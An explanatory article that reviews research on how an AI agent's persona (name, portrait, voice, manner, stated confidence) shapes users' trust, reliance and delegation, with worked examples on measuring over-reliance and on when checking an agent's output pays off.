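# How an AI Agent's Persona Affects User Trust and Delegation

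## What are personas, trust, reliance and delegation?

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, works out the steps and performs them through other software, such as an email program, web browser or spreadsheet. Its persona is the character it presents to users: its name, appearance, voice, tone, job title and stated confidence, and how it adapts to them. Since the 1990s, psychologists, computer scientists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have asked how such features change what people believe about a machine and how much they leave to it.

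Suppose a company uses an agent to check expense claims, and the agent gets one claim in twenty wrong. Half of the staff see a plain panel headed "Expense Checker", while the other half see the same software under the name Maya, with a portrait, a greeting by first name and a cheerful closing line. In either version, a batch of forty claims contains two errors on average. An employee who carefully rechecks all forty will catch all the errors, but one who rechecks ten at random will miss one and a half on average. If Maya's friendliness leads staff to recheck ten claims instead of forty, the company pays for more mistakes even though the agent is equally reliable in both versions. Staff who find the cheerfulness childish might instead check every claim by hand and lose the time the agent would have saved them.

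The response can differ because nobody can see reliability directly. On the first day, an employee has no record of the agent's successes and failures, and even later will notice errors only in the claims that somebody rechecks. The agent's portrait and greeting are visible from the start. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, found that trust often rests on surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. In one survey it cites, of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as its speed of response, a physical address and photographs of the organisation.

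### The layers of a persona

Lee and See used the word "agent" before the present software existed, for any automation or other person that acts on the world on someone's behalf. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegation to systems such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, distinguishes AI agents from earlier automation, which worked within a fixed set of actions and predefined workflows. An AI agent interprets vague instructions and so has far more discretion. Unlike an autopilot holding a heading, an agent told to "sort out the Lisbon trip" has to decide what would complete the task.

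Designers can easily change an agent's persona without changing the underlying system. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of adjustable AI personalities, participants saw example characters that each had an androgynous avatar, a descriptive name, a short profile and a set of trait values. The software copied the user's slider settings into the model's instructions, with a direction to let the personality show through behaviour and style. A few lines of text like these can make an agent blunt or chatty without necessarily making it any better at the task.

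*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an agent's name, exterior, sound, interior and behaviour all shape trust in it, and that a name that is easy to remember and pronounce makes a better first impression. The framework doesn't measure these effects, but its list is a sensible start. A slightly different division is more useful for the question of reliability.

| Layer | Examples | What a user can learn from it about reliability |
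|---|---|---|
| Appearance and name | Portrait, avatar, "Maya", "Expense Checker" | Normally nothing |
| Voice and tone | Human-sounding or synthetic speech, small talk, formality | Normally nothing |
| Role label | "Tool", "tax expert", "junior analyst" | The intended use, if the label is honest |
| Stated confidence | "90% sure", "probably", a coloured bar | The chance that this output is right, if the statements track accuracy |
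| Personalization | Use of the person's history, goals or preferred style | How well the output fits the person, which is a separate matter from its truth |

The right-hand column is based on the principle that a feature can help a user tell good output from bad only if it varies with the quality of the output. Maya's portrait is the same beside correct and wrong decisions, so a decision shown with it is 95 per cent likely to be correct, just as it would be without it. Suppose instead that the agent marks thirty of the forty claims "sure" and ten "unsure", and that both errors are among the ten. An employee who has time to recheck only ten claims can then choose the unsure ones and catch both errors, whereas rechecking ten at random would catch half an error on average. If the agent marks every claim "sure", the label, like the portrait, doesn't help the employee find the errors.

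Designers can tie an agent's looks or sound to its accuracy. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the brightness of a display showed how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight. Lee and See thought that varying how synthetic a voice sounds might have a similar effect. An avatar that frowned at doubtful claims would also give users information about accuracy, but few avatars do anything like this.

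### Why people respond socially to machines

A portrait can matter even to an adult who knows that Maya is software. The best-known explanation is the "Computers Are Social Actors" paradigm, which Clifford Nass and his collaborators developed from the early 1990s. They argued that the social rules that guide how people treat each other also apply to how people treat computers. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes and other social habits to computers. They called this response mindless, meaning that people follow the social rule without first deciding that the machine deserves it.

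The classic experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated its performance on that same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. With only ten students in each condition, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. People are kinder about a person's work when that person asks for their opinion, and the students seemed to treat the computer the same way.

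In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found no difference (5.7 on both machines). Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new to them, but also allows that participants today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite in both rooms. The original result may also be partly due to its small sample.

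How far the paradigm applies to present-day agents is less clear than writers on either side suggest. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects it to hold for chatbots and language models because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. The part of this expectation that rests on novelty will weaken as chatbots become ordinary. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposed revision in which experienced users gradually develop separate habits for machines and stop applying the ones they use with people. A notice that Maya is an AI does not settle the question either, because the social cues remain on the screen, as *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) points out. The notice may, however, change how people read those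 cues.

Anthropomorphism is a different idea, although the two often travel together. It means that a person attributes human qualities, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human; one can be polite to a machine out of habit and attribute nothing to it. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, in *On seeing human* (2007), set out three factors that make such attribution more or less likely:

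- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know most about human beings, and they apply this knowledge to other things when something brings it to mind. A pair of eyes or a voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's research.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to explain and understand how the things around them behave, and human motives offer a ready explanation.
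- **Sociality motivation.** People want contact and affiliation.

Only the first of these is largely under the designer's control. A lonely employee and a busy one may see the same Maya quite differently, and people may explain even a faceless agent's behaviour in human terms if it is puzzling enough. *Social Cognition Unbound* (2010), by the same three psychologists, notes that attributing human qualities to something affects whether people regard it as capable of social influence and as accountable for its actions.

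### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Earlier writers had used the word more loosely, some for an expectation about how another party would behave and a few for the act of taking a risk. The most widely used definition, published by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, was a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party's actions. Lee and See sorted these meanings with a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of following the agent's advice or using its work.

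Trust and reliance need separate definitions because workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own ability also affect what the person does. A definition that merged the two would count those effects as changes in trust. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe decisions to learn about reliance. *From Fixed to Flexible* used questionnaire items such as "I can rely on AI systems", which measures an attitude even though it contains the word "rely". *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that studies usually measure reliance by whether people follow an AI system's advice over an expert's, or by their confidence in its response. The confidence measure is closer to a measure of attitude. The paper also distinguishes reliance from persuasion, which is a change of opinion. For example, someone with no opinion about two mortgages can take the one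 an agent recommends, which is reliance without a change of opinion.

It is fairly common for people to trust automation without using it. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it, or for whom engaging it takes more effort than it saves. For example, a user might trust an agent to write a two-line email but write it themselves because the instructions would take three lines.

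People can also use automation without trusting it. They will rely on a faulty system if they know about the fault in advance and can work around it. For example, an employee who knows that an expense agent misreads foreign currencies may still use it for everything else. People also rely on automation when they have little confidence in themselves. Their stated preferences can contradict their behavior. In research by Dzindolet and colleagues that Lee and See cite, participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

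### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and distrust falls short of it, so more trust is not always better. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

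A user's trust in an agent can be accurate on average but wrong for each task. Suppose an agent books travel correctly 98 per cent of the time and summarises contracts correctly 70 per cent of the time. If the tasks are equally frequent, a user who expects 84 per cent on both is right on average, but trusts the bookings too little and the summaries too much. Operators in process-control experiments did better, since a fault in one controller did not lower their trust in others that worked independently. Those controllers were visibly separate. It seems plausible that users will find it harder to tell apart the strengths and weaknesses of an agent that does everything under one name and face.

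Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A new user has little evidence about performance, so early trust may depend on purpose, or on something close to faith. A persona can influence this early trust, because a warm manner suggests good intentions and the word "colleague" brings expectations with it. The first impression can then last, because people monitor highly trusted automation less often and so may miss its occasional faults. People don't use automation they distrust, so they don't get to see whether it is reliable. Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", and to evaluate carefully any humanlike feature, such as a synthetic conversational partner.

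The behavioural terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result, so that operators are left with whatever tasks were not automated. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

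Lee and See illustrate misuse with two accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over, and the plane crashed. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for at least a day after its navigation system failed, then ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches 99 of every 100 real faults and sounds wrongly in one of every 100 fault-free checks. If one check in a thousand involves a fault, 100,000 checks produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in ten is real, so it is understandable that operators learn to ignore the alarm.

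AI researchers now mostly use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output, or declining to delegate when the agent would have been right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output. Lee and See caution that it can be sensible to rely on imperfect automation even though some outcomes will be wrong, because checking also takes effort.

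### Taking advice and delegating

Most of these ideas developed around machines that either advised an operator or ran one well-defined process. Delegation to an AI agent is broader. *Babysitting AI Agents* defines it as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which delegation is a series of decisions about who does what that also involves transferring responsibility and accountability, setting clear roles and boundaries, and establishing trust. It distinguishes this from simple outsourcing that a subroutine could handle.

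A person who takes advice can reject each answer before anything happens, whereas a person who delegates decides once, in advance, and may see the result only after the agent has sent the emails or paid the invoices. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and can't be corrected, it will complete a twenty-step task about 67 per cent of the time (0.98 to the twentieth power). A user whose trust is well calibrated for single answers would therefore trust the agent too much if they extended the same trust to the whole task.

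It is also harder to learn about an agent that acts than about one that advises. Lee and See note that operators can observe automation that gathers information without relying on it, but can observe automation that carries out actions only by relying on it. A user can compare an agent's restaurant tips with their own taste for a month at no risk, but to find out how it handles a supplier dispute, someone has to let it handle one or at least set up a trial.

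An experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which Lee and See report, is close to the case of Maya and the plain panel. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew that an automatic controller would take over, while others believed that another operator would, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust fell quickly in both groups when the controller performed badly. But trust was more closely tied to the decision to delegate when participants knew that they were dealing with automation. Participants who thought that they were dealing with a person delegated more if they believed that others saw them as untrustworthy. The researchers' explanation was that an operator may feel solely responsible for what a machine does, but only partly responsible for work shared with a person. People can use Maya without believing that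 it is human, so the result does not transfer directly. But if a humanlike persona shifts the sense of responsibility even a little, it could change how much people delegate without changing their trust scores.

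## How can too much or too little reliance be measured?

Suppose the company with the expense agent surveys its staff after a month. On a seven-point trust scale, those who work with Maya average 5.8 and those who work with the plain panel average 5.1. These scores measure attitudes, but they don't show which group approved more bad claims. They also don't show whether either group trusts the agent too much or too little, because the survey doesn't measure how often the agent is wrong. An average of 5.8 might be far too high if the agent misjudges one claim in three, and a little low if it almost never errs.

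People who report more trust in an AI system tend to follow its recommendations somewhat more often. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation was 0.43, so trust scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often participants followed the advice. But people who follow more advice will also follow more bad advice unless they can recognise it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants with higher trust were more likely to adopt the AI's verdict when it would correct their mistake, but also more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one, though both associations were weak. A trust questionnaire alone can't show which effect mattered more.

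Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments that measure appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Their search returned 729 results, and they kept 22 studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Twenty of the 22 also collected ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Some behavioural measures have the same weakness. Eight studies reported how often users agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure takes into account whether the AI was right. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of the final decisions, which will also rise if users simply copy a good system.

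### Answering twice

Twenty of the 22 studies use a two-step design from older research on human advisers. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can record whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right. That gives eight possible combinations, and Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views of how to score them.

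Ten studies take the traditional view, which compares only the AI's advice with the user's final answer. Another ten take the appropriateness view, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues, which also considers the user's first answer and counts only questions on which the user and the AI initially disagreed. The remaining two take the dominance view, which keeps all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer and classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Its labels can be confusing because a user who drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one is said to show "beneficial over-reliance", which is not over-reliance in the usual sense.

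The user's first answer matters because people can agree with an agent without relying on it. Suppose an employee and an agent each decide whether 100 expense claims are valid, and the agent judges 80 correctly. Working alone, the employee correctly judges 56 of those 80 and about 10 of the other 20. The employee then sees the agent's verdicts and ignores them all. On the traditional view, the employee accepted 70 per cent of the agent's correct verdicts (56 of 80) and about half of its wrong ones, though the agent had no influence.

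Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem with two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance.** Among the cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right, this is the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance.** Among the cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong, this is the share in which the user kept the correct answer.

The employee who ignores the agent scores 0 out of 24 on relative AI reliance and 10 out of 10 on relative self-reliance, which describes the behaviour correctly. Someone who always adopted the agent's verdict would score 24 out of 24 and 0 out of 10. Researchers need both ratios because a design that improves one can harm the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

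The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on the denominator. Suppose the employee now replaces five of those ten correct answers with the agent's wrong ones. Relative self-reliance falls to 50 per cent, because the employee over-relied in half of the cases where the agent could have misled them. The formula for over-reliance in Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same five cases by all 34 initial disagreements, which gives 15 per cent. Under the traditional view, the ten mistakes that the employee and the agent shared from the start also count, so the rate is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Anyone comparing rates of over-reliance across studies therefore needs to check what each is a percentage of.

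The two-step design has drawbacks, several of which Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. Answering alone first changes the task and may reduce over-reliance. It may also anchor people to their first answer, which could be why participants who saw no explanations switched in only 30 per cent of the cases where they should have. The experiment also needed many AI errors, so the researchers selected reviews of which the AI classified only half correctly, compared with 86 per cent normally. People might treat such an unreliable AI differently from one they would use in practice.

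Reliance is even harder to measure when users delegate a whole task, because someone who has already done the task has little reason to hand it over. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the user's first answer from the work of people without AI, though they regard this as an approximation too. For whole tasks, recording which finished outputs users accept is often more practical.

### Leniency and discrimination

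Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, 80 of them correctly. A company presents the same outputs under three personas, and users accept or reject each one.

| | Persona A | Persona B | Persona C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 73 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Right accepted plus wrong rejected (of 100) | 75 | 83 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 1.35 | 1.36 | 2.56 |
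| Criterion | 0 | −0.68 | 0 |

B does eight points better than A on the simple count in the third row, but its users accept more correct and more incorrect outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and judgement, separates a person's general willingness to accept outputs from their ability to tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

The theory assumes that each output gives the user some impression of how sound it is. Right outputs seem sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, so the user has to draw a line somewhere and accept whatever falls above it. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impression of right outputs and that of wrong ones, in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the line. Researchers estimate sensitivity from the two acceptance rates, using the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on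 the normal curve:

sensitivity = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Under persona A, the shares are 75 and 25 per cent, so sensitivity is 0.674 − (−0.674), or about 1.35. Under B, they are 91.25 and 50 per cent, so sensitivity is 1.356 − 0, almost the same as under A. B has made users more lenient without helping them recognise errors. Under C, the shares are 90 and 10 per cent, and sensitivity is about 2.56. The criterion is minus half the sum of the two z values, so zero is neutral and a negative number is lenient.

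Whether B's leniency is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong output. Suppose accepting a right output gains 1, accepting a wrong one loses c, and rejecting any output scores 0. A then scores 60 − 5c and B scores 73 − 10c, so B is better only when c is below 2.6. c may be that low for internal notes that anyone can correct later, but probably not for payments to suppliers. C is better than A whatever c is, and better than B unless c is below one eighth. Users can also be too strict. If c is 1, someone who accepts everything unread scores 60, while users of A score only 55.

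*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best criterion, based on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Given the sensitivity of A and B and an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time, A's neutral criterion is best when c is 4, and B's is best when c is about 1.6. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, describe over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. They warn that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

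The sensitivity formula assumes that users' impressions of right outputs vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones, and it gives an infinite result if a user accepts all or none of either kind. Peh and colleagues recommend adding 0.5 to each count of accepted outputs and 1 to each total, and estimating sensitivity across several test items. Small samples make the estimate imprecise even without such extremes. If a user accepts 10 of 20 wrong outputs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

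*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. It counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, so its rates correspond closely to Schemmer's two ratios. People adopted 34 per cent of the AI's correct advice and resisted 80 per cent of its wrong advice. Those averages imply a sensitivity of only about 0.43. People also resisted most of the correct advice, so their high rate of resistance to wrong advice is not in itself a sign of good judgement.

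Appropriate reliance can likewise appear to improve through leniency alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart. The result resembles the change from persona A to persona B, but is smaller.

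Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each output was right. Suppose an agent is right about 95 per cent of routine claims, and the employee would do worse alone and can't tell which ones the agent gets wrong. Accepting all the agent's answers is sensible, yet the usual scoring counts one in twenty acceptances as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the users' shortfall in performance into the loss from relying on the agent too much or too little overall and the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases.

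In a reanalysis of an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, users followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. This hurt their performance little, and most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A persona that only made those users warier would therefore have helped them very little. The method is hard to apply because researchers have to estimate how well the ideal decision-maker would do, and they can easily set that benchmark too high when every question has a different text.

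### When a check is worth its cost

So far the examples have ignored the cost of inspecting an output. Someone who delegates a task usually has to decide whether to check the result before knowing much about it. Let p be the agent's reliability, q the share of errors that a check catches, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and k the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With one, the user pays k and still loses (1 − p) × (1 − q) × L on average from errors that the check misses. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

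(1 − p) × q × L > k

The expense agent gets one claim in twenty wrong. If a check costs £2 in staff time and catches 80 per cent of errors, and a wrong decision costs £100, then a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × £100, or £4. Checking is worthwhile as long as the agent is less than 97.5 per cent reliable. But if Maya's manner leads an employee to believe that the agent is 99 per cent reliable, a check seems to save only 80p. The employee therefore skips it, and the company is on average £2 worse off per claim than if the employee had checked.

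The rule makes several assumptions:

- The user knows all four quantities and cares only about the average loss.
- The check happens early enough to prevent the loss, and L is net of the cost of putting the error right.
- The check never leads the user to reject correct work. If it does, the cost of those false alarms adds to k.
- All outputs are equally likely to be wrong. If some are riskier than others, the user should apply the rule to each group separately.
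- The check has no value as a way of learning about the agent.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a condition of the same form. In their model, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, so the benefit of finding it depends on how likely the worker is to succeed and how much effort the attempt takes. They also separate the worker's interests from the institution's. An employee who bears only £20 of the £100 loss would spend £2 on a check to save an expected 80p, and so has good reason to skip it. A low rate of checking is therefore weak evidence that a persona has misled anyone, unless the researchers know how much an error costs the person who decides whether to check.

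The effort needed to check an agent's work also varies by task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting fields from documents, where checking takes much less effort than doing the work, with judgement-heavy work, where checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision. The same persona could therefore do little harm in one task and a lot in another, even if it changed users' beliefs about reliability by the same amount in both.

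In Lijo's (2026) model of checking, from *Counting the Bandages*, people are more likely to find an error the longer they look. In one example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average. A worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses about 33 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A worker who believes that errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. Both losses assume that errors are common enough for some checking to be worthwhile. If the model is right, time saved is a poor measure of a persona's success, because over-trust also saves time. Lijo tested the model's prediction only on an AI reviewer, which checked less and missed more errors when told that errors were rarer than they were.

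Lijo's method also shows how much evidence a user would need before giving up checks. The expense agent's threshold is an error rate of 2.5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent is below it, a user would have to audit 119 consecutive outputs and find no errors. This assumes that the audits catch every error, which the employee's ordinary check does not. Few users will have such a record in their first weeks with an agent.

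### Trust games, advice weights and source clicks

In a trust game, a method from experimental economics, a player receives some money and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, often by three, and the partner decides how much to return. When the partner is an AI agent, the amount sent measures the player's willingness to be vulnerable to it. The game's advantage over a questionnaire is that the player has something to lose. But it mainly measures whether players expect the partner to share fairly, and people may expect an agent to be fair yet doubt that it can do a task such as reading an invoice. The amount sent also depends on the player's attitude to risk. The game can show whether players distinguish good partners from bad ones only if the experimenter varies how the partners behave.

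Advice weighting suits numerical estimates, for which "accept" and "reject" are too crude. The weight of advice is the change in the user's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a user expects a flight to cost £400, the agent says £500 and the user settles on £425, the weight of advice is 0.25, because the user moved a quarter of the way towards the agent's figure. This measure captures partial influence, which a count of how often users switch answers would miss, but it can't be calculated when the advice matches the user's first estimate. The weight would also be 0.25 whether the flight turned out to cost £400 or £500, so researchers have to compare the weights that users give to accurate and inaccurate advice.

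Researchers can also record whether users open the sources an agent cites. Software can log these clicks without interrupting anyone, and each click suggests an attempt to verify. Clicks don't show whether the user read or understood the source, and a user who already knows the answer has no need to click. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* did not measure clicks, but it found that participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. Sceptical people may look at evidence more often, or the evidence may make them sceptical. A count of clicks also doesn't provide q, the share of errors that people find when they look, which is the useful figure for the checking rule.

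### When no answer is known to be correct

Schemmer's ratios, sensitivity and the checking rule all require a way to decide what counts as an error. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed reliance measures mostly on classification tasks, where each question has a fixed answer, and have done little work on generative AI, where there often isn't one. A travel plan or a speech, for example, can be better or worse in many ways without being right or wrong.

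Researchers can measure over-reliance by planting errors in an AI's suggestions. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a task in which participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten of the suggestions were plausible and ten were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. The researchers defined over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions in a participant's list. This lets researchers score an open-ended task for errors, but only blatant ones, and a participant who copied nothing would get a perfect score. Counting the plausible suggestions that people rejected would help to identify under-reliance, although people may reject a plausible idea because they have a better one.

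*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests recording how much of an AI's output a person adopts, such as the number of words or suggestions. This does not show whether the reliance is appropriate, since someone who keeps 90 per cent of a draft may have read it carefully or not at all. For subjective tasks, the paper also recommends looking at whether users reach their goals, how they feel and what they do later. The consequences of advice or plans may take days or weeks to appear, and many other things will have influenced them by then, so researchers need a comparison group.

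Reliance on personal and moral advice is even harder to measure, because people may disagree about what a good outcome is. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead examines which AI advisers people choose when the advisers differ in how closely their decisions and reasoning match the person's own. These choices show people's preferences but can't establish that someone relied too much on an adviser. People might also choose an adviser only because it always agrees with them.

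Even if researchers know which outputs are correct, they still need to find out why users accept them. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that one person may accept a correct output after examining the evidence, while another accepts it because something in the interface encourages deference. Both count as appropriate reliance if researchers check only whether the output was correct. To test whether a persona affects acceptance, researchers can randomly assign people to different personas and show them identical outputs. If acceptance rises when only the name and portrait change, the evidence in the output can't be the cause. This method also works for outputs with no single correct answer, such as a speech or a travel plan, but it can't then show whether the persona made people rely too much or corrected a tendency to rely too little.

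## Do humanlike names, faces, voices and manners raise trust?

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), an early and much-cited study, tested whether a humanlike persona makes people trust a machine more. One hundred people used a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and some had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a female voice. All of them had an unavoidable simulated crash caused by another driver. Reported trust was lowest for the ordinary car and highest for Iris, and heart rates and filmed reactions to the crash were consistent with these ratings. Participants with Iris also blamed their car less for the crash than participants with the unnamed self-driving car did.

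The two self-driving cars drove equally well, so the difference between them must have come from the persona. But Iris had a name, a gender and a voice together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Iris also never made a mistake. The result is good evidence that such cues can increase trust in a competent machine, but it doesn't show whether people would also trust Iris when it was about to fail. A steady heart rate also doesn't directly measure whether someone would choose to hand over control.

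### Correlations between human-likeness and trust

Most later research agrees with the 2014 result, at least when researchers ask people how much they trust an agent. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between an agent's humanlike features and trust. Psychologists usually call a correlation of around 0.3 moderate, which would mean that human-likeness accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in trust. Of the four features examined, the paper's summary lists movement, personality and voice as moderately correlated with trust, but not appearance.

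The link was stronger for software agents than for physical robots, for agents that served people than for those that collaborated with them, and in remote studies than in face-to-face ones. These results suggest a fairly strong link for Maya, the expense agent with a portrait and a cheerful manner. But Maya works in an office, and Zhou and colleagues found that in organisations the link was weaker for appearance and personality and stronger for voice. If these patterns are causal, the company would gain more trust by giving Maya a voice than by improving the portrait.

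The association between anthropomorphism and trust also seems to vary by culture. Gupta and Chauhan (2026), in *Bridging the trust gap*, combined forty publications on chatbots and found that it was stronger in Eastern than in Western cultures, and weaker where people are more individualistic. In Western cultures, trust depended more on whether the chatbot seemed useful.

It is hard to know how much the agents' design contributes to these correlations. A user whose first few requests go well may come to see an agent as both more humanlike and more trustworthy. Questionnaires can also produce a correlation if they use nearly identical questions to measure humanlikeness and trust.

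*The Importance of Distrust in Trusting Digital Worker Chatbots* reports a March 2023 experiment in which American participants watched a one-minute video of an accountant, then imagined they had lost $60,000 on shares and needed tax help. The accountant was either a real woman or an avatar called Anna, who introduced herself as a digital worker trained by AI. The 781 people in the analysis found the avatar less humanlike and less intelligent than the real woman, and those who saw the accountant as more humanlike were more willing to hire her. But the human-likeness scale included the statement "The expert will be caring", and the trust scale asked whether the expert would show care and concern, so people who agreed with one would probably agree with the other, whatever the accountant looked like.

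In the statistical model, seeing the avatar had no direct effect on trust or willingness to hire, although the two groups' average scores differed. The avatar most likely mattered only because it changed how humanlike and capable the expert seemed. It changed these impressions less than one might expect. Participants rated how much the expert seemed like a real human being on a seven-point scale, and the avatar averaged 4.6, above the midpoint, just after it had told them what it was.

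Experiments that change only the wording of a description have found much smaller effects on trust. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation (2024)* compared people's trust in systems described in human terms with their trust in systems described without them. In its first study, people chose the system described in human terms in 1,278 of 2,505 cases, or 51 per cent. Men chose it 53 per cent of the time and women 49 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Words such as "understands" or "thinks" apparently do little on their own to make people trust a product.

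### The uncanny valley

Making an agent more humanlike might also reduce trust. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, find them eerie when they are almost human, and warm to them again once they are nearly indistinguishable from people. This drop in warmth is called the uncanny valley. If people distrust what they find eerie, a company that replaces Maya's cartoon portrait with a nearly lifelike face could lose trust.

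*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. Many found that eeriness reduced trust, while others found no significant effect. Most of the studies used still pictures or imagined scenarios, and most measured trust only by asking participants about it. Such studies can't show whether an odd-looking face that puts someone off in a photograph would still matter much after the agent had handled invoices correctly for a week.

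Several studies never produced an uncanny valley, so they couldn't show how it affects trust. If people trust a lifelike avatar less than a cartoon one, they may be reacting to its almost-human face, or they may just prefer cartoons. To detect an uncanny valley, researchers need at least three levels of human-likeness. Alipour and colleagues describe a stricter standard of five levels, with separate ratings of how human each one looks.

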